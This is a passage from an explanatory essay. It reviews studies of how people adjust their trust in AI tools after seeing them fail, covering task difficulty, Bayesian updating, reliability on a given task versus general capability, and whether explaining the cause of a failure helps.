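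Vafa and colleagues were most interested in the consequences for users. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who has seen B solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with all three subjects. If the user gives B equal numbers of problems from each, it gets a third of them wrong. The user gives A only arithmetic, and A gets everything right. The more capable model does worse on the questions it receives because its abilities don't follow the pattern people expect.

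Vafa and colleagues compared people's predicted confidence with the answers of eight language models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best. When mistakes counted so heavily that a user would rely on a model only if at least 99% sure of its answer, GPT-4 came last. They conclude that people can become overconfident in the most capable models after a short interaction.

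The evidence for this ranking is thin. In the high-stakes setting, the scores ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model, and they rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The score in that setting depends almost entirely on how confident people are about the questions a model gets wrong, which is slightly over 60% for both models. The score also averages over a model's mistakes, so it doesn't reflect that GPT-4 makes fewer of them. If GPT-4 were wrong on 20% of questions and Alpaca on 60%, a user who accepted answers in proportion to their confidence would accept about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions from GPT-4 and about 37 from Alpaca. GPT-4's mistakes may be slightly harder to anticipate, but that doesn't make it the worse choice overall.

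### When easy errors made little difference

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people are less likely to use an AI tool after seeing it fail on easy tasks than after seeing it fail on hard ones. The tool draws diagrams from written instructions. The 577 participants first watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others saw it fail on the most complex ones.

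Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. If their bid was higher than a randomly drawn price, they got to use the tool and paid that price, not their bid, so it was in their interest to bid what they thought using it was worth. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 when the failures were on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

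This result doesn't show that easy failures make no difference. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true gap could be about three cents, as much as the gap between one failure and three. Anthis and colleagues also found that easy failures did more to lower people's agreement with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". That effect was small and only just significant, but the statements are about AI in general, not the diagram tool. Easy failures may have made people think less of AI without changing what they would pay for help with a particular diagram.

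In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did bid significantly less when the tool's five failures were on easy diagrams. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference, perhaps because they had already heard that AI can fail at simple things. Anthis and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, so the result still needs to be tested in a new experiment.

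### Too slow, and too broad

Human projection concerns which failures change people's opinion of an AI most. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how much their opinion changes. Its 240 participants checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about pictures with a simulated AI whose accuracy was fixed for each task. As people saw the AI succeed and fail, they changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes's theorem says they should have.

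The Bayesian benchmark treats a person's first estimate as if it came from a number of imagined earlier trials. Someone who expects 80% accuracy, with the confidence of having seen ten trials, starts from eight successes and two failures. After one real failure, their new estimate should be 8/11, or about 73%. Someone who lowers their estimate only half that much, to about 76%, has underreacted. But if their 80% had the weight of forty trials, the new estimate should be 32/41, or about 78%, and 76% would be an overreaction. Whether people update too slowly therefore depends partly on how firmly they held their first opinion, which is hard to measure.

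The bids for the diagram tool also changed less than its observed success rate, which fell from 90% to 50%. Ignoring risk aversion, a bid of $0.27 for a $0.50 reward implies a 54% chance of success, and a bid of $0.21 implies 42%. But participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so their bids may also reflect doubts about their own skill.

Biswas and colleagues found that opinions carried over from one task to the next. A final estimate 10 points higher on one task went with a first estimate 3 to 4 points higher on the next. They expected rational users to start afresh, since an AI's accuracy can differ between tasks. But this would be right only if performance on one task were unrelated to performance on another. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a user who doesn't know which model they have should carry over some of what they have learned, and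 the participants' mistake may have been smaller than it looks. Some of the carryover could also reflect participants' general optimism about AI.

### How the findings fit together

People can be slow to update their opinion of an AI and still react harshly when it fails at something easy. Suppose a failure should lower someone's estimate of the AI's ability by 8 points, whether the task is easy or hard for people. Someone who lowers it by 6 points after an easy failure and 2 after a hard one moves half as far as they should on average, but reacts three times as strongly to the easy failure. A viral miscount can seem to have a large effect because the people who share it are reacting to a very easy task, or because they already had a low opinion of AI.

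People generalize when two tasks seem to draw on the same ability, as the mathematics problems did. A television comedy and arithmetic don't seem to, which would also explain why people's judgments didn't change for most of Vafa and colleagues' pairs. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest this explanation.

The diagram experiment is harder to reconcile with the parenting one, because both measured willingness to use the AI and only one found an effect. One difference is what people could learn from the errors. The diagram tool failed on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, in an order that made the pattern easy to see, and participants then bid on specific diagrams. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for the rest. The new diagrams included both kinds, so the average bid might be about the same whichever kind the tool had failed on.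 The parents saw two strange answers with no obvious pattern and had to accept or reject the whole chatbot.

Anthis and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They distinguish between how well a tool's abilities match people's expectations and how clearly people can see what those abilities are. A calculator's abilities are very unlike a human's, since it is superb at arithmetic and useless at conversation, but people don't mind because they know what it can do. If this is right, failures on easy tasks put people off mainly when people can't tell what else will go wrong. The diagram experiment doesn't test this directly, since the pattern was equally clear in both conditions.

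People may also lose more trust in an AI when it fails at a task they can do themselves. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people identified images with an automated aid and rated their trust after every trial. Failures changed trust more than successes did. Trust fell slightly more after a failure if the person had already identified the image correctly alone, although this difference was only marginally significant. Nearly every user can count the letters in "strawberry" alone, which may be one reason why the error was so damaging.

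### Capable in general, or reliable on this task

Someone who sees a chatbot fail may want to know whether it is generally capable, or whether they can rely on it for the task at hand. The same failure can be strong evidence about its reliability on that task but weak evidence about its general capability.

In the worked example, an explained miscount lowered the probability of high general capability only from 0.5 to 0.47. Now suppose that the model either counts letters reliably, with 95% accuracy, or unreliably, with 30% accuracy, and that we start with even odds. After one miscount, the probability that it is reliable is

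(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 0.07.

One wrong letter count barely changes our opinion of the model's general capability, but it gives us a good reason not to use the model for counting letters. Finding the cause can give us less reason to doubt the model's general capability and more reason to distrust it on this task. If the model miscounts because it never learned the spelling of its tokens, it will probably miscount similar words again, whereas a random slip might not recur.

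Most users need a model that is reliable at their particular task. A person who writes crosswords should stop using a model that can't work reliably with the letters in words, even if it has proved many theorems. A person who wants help with a tax question learns little from a miscount of letters and should test the model on tax questions. General capability matters more to people deciding how to regulate AI, or whether to train for a job that AI may take over, because they need to know how well AI will do tasks that nobody has tested it on.

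People don't keep these judgments apart very well. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 participants predicted how much water two fictional crops would need. They received a simple rule for one crop, which made their predictions fairly accurate, but had to work out a rule for the other from experience and did worse. They could hand either prediction to an AI, which was either excellent at both crops or made systematic errors on one.

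The two tasks were independent, so errors on one crop should not have affected how people used the AI for the other. When the AI made errors on the hard crop, people used it less for the easy one, even though it was still better at it than they were. But when it made errors on the easy crop, they used it *more* for the hard one. Human projection would lead us to expect the opposite, since failing at the easy task should lower people's opinion of the AI the most. One possible explanation is that people like to divide the work, so once they were doing the easy crop themselves, they may have been happier to leave the hard one to the AI.

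*Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs* (2025) applies the same principle to languages, and argues that people who use an assistant in two languages should judge it separately in each. This is good advice if the failures in each language are unrelated, but an explanation can show that they share a cause. If a tokenizer cuts both languages into unhelpful pieces, bad results in one are a reason to be careful with the other. How far users should generalize from a failure depends on how much else its cause affects, which they normally can't see.

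### Does it help to tell people the cause?

If people misjudge failures because they don't know what caused them, telling them should help. The nearest test, *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), didn't involve language models. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with advice from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had been told why the aid might err. Students who had been told why trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

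The explanation stopped people from rejecting a good aid over a few errors, but it also led them to ignore errors that were a useful warning about a poor one. "It's only the tokenizer" could similarly reassure people about a model whether or not the model is any good.

Telling people *where* an AI fails has had better results. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), participants became more accurate after reading short descriptions of the kinds of cases that an AI tended to get wrong. They sometimes overruled the AI on those cases. They also relied on it more for everything else, because the known errors now seemed confined to a few groups. This is close to what a good explanation of a narrow failure should achieve, but it helps only if the description is complete. If the same cause affects cases that the description leaves out, relying on the AI more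 for those cases is a mistake.

No published study seems to have tested whether people judge a language model's other abilities more accurately after they are told why it failed. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that simple disclaimers about an AI's pattern of performance might help, and Anthis and colleagues propose giving some participants explicit information about a tool's errors, but neither group has tested its idea. Among studies of language models, the black-box version of the mathematics experiment comes closest. It made people less likely to treat the AI like a person, but it didn't explain any particular error.

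A simple experiment could test directly whether people understand explanations of a model's failures. Researchers would show everyone a real failure and tell only half of them its cause, which would affect little besides spelling in some cases and many tasks in others. Everyone would then predict how the model does on a varied set of new tasks, and the researchers would compare the predictions with its actual results. If people understand the explanation, it should raise their estimates when the cause is narrow and raise them much less, or even lower them, when the cause is broad. If it raises them equally in both cases, people are treating any explanation as an excuse. A third group could receive a true but irrelevant fact about how the model works, to check whether technical language alone restores their trust.
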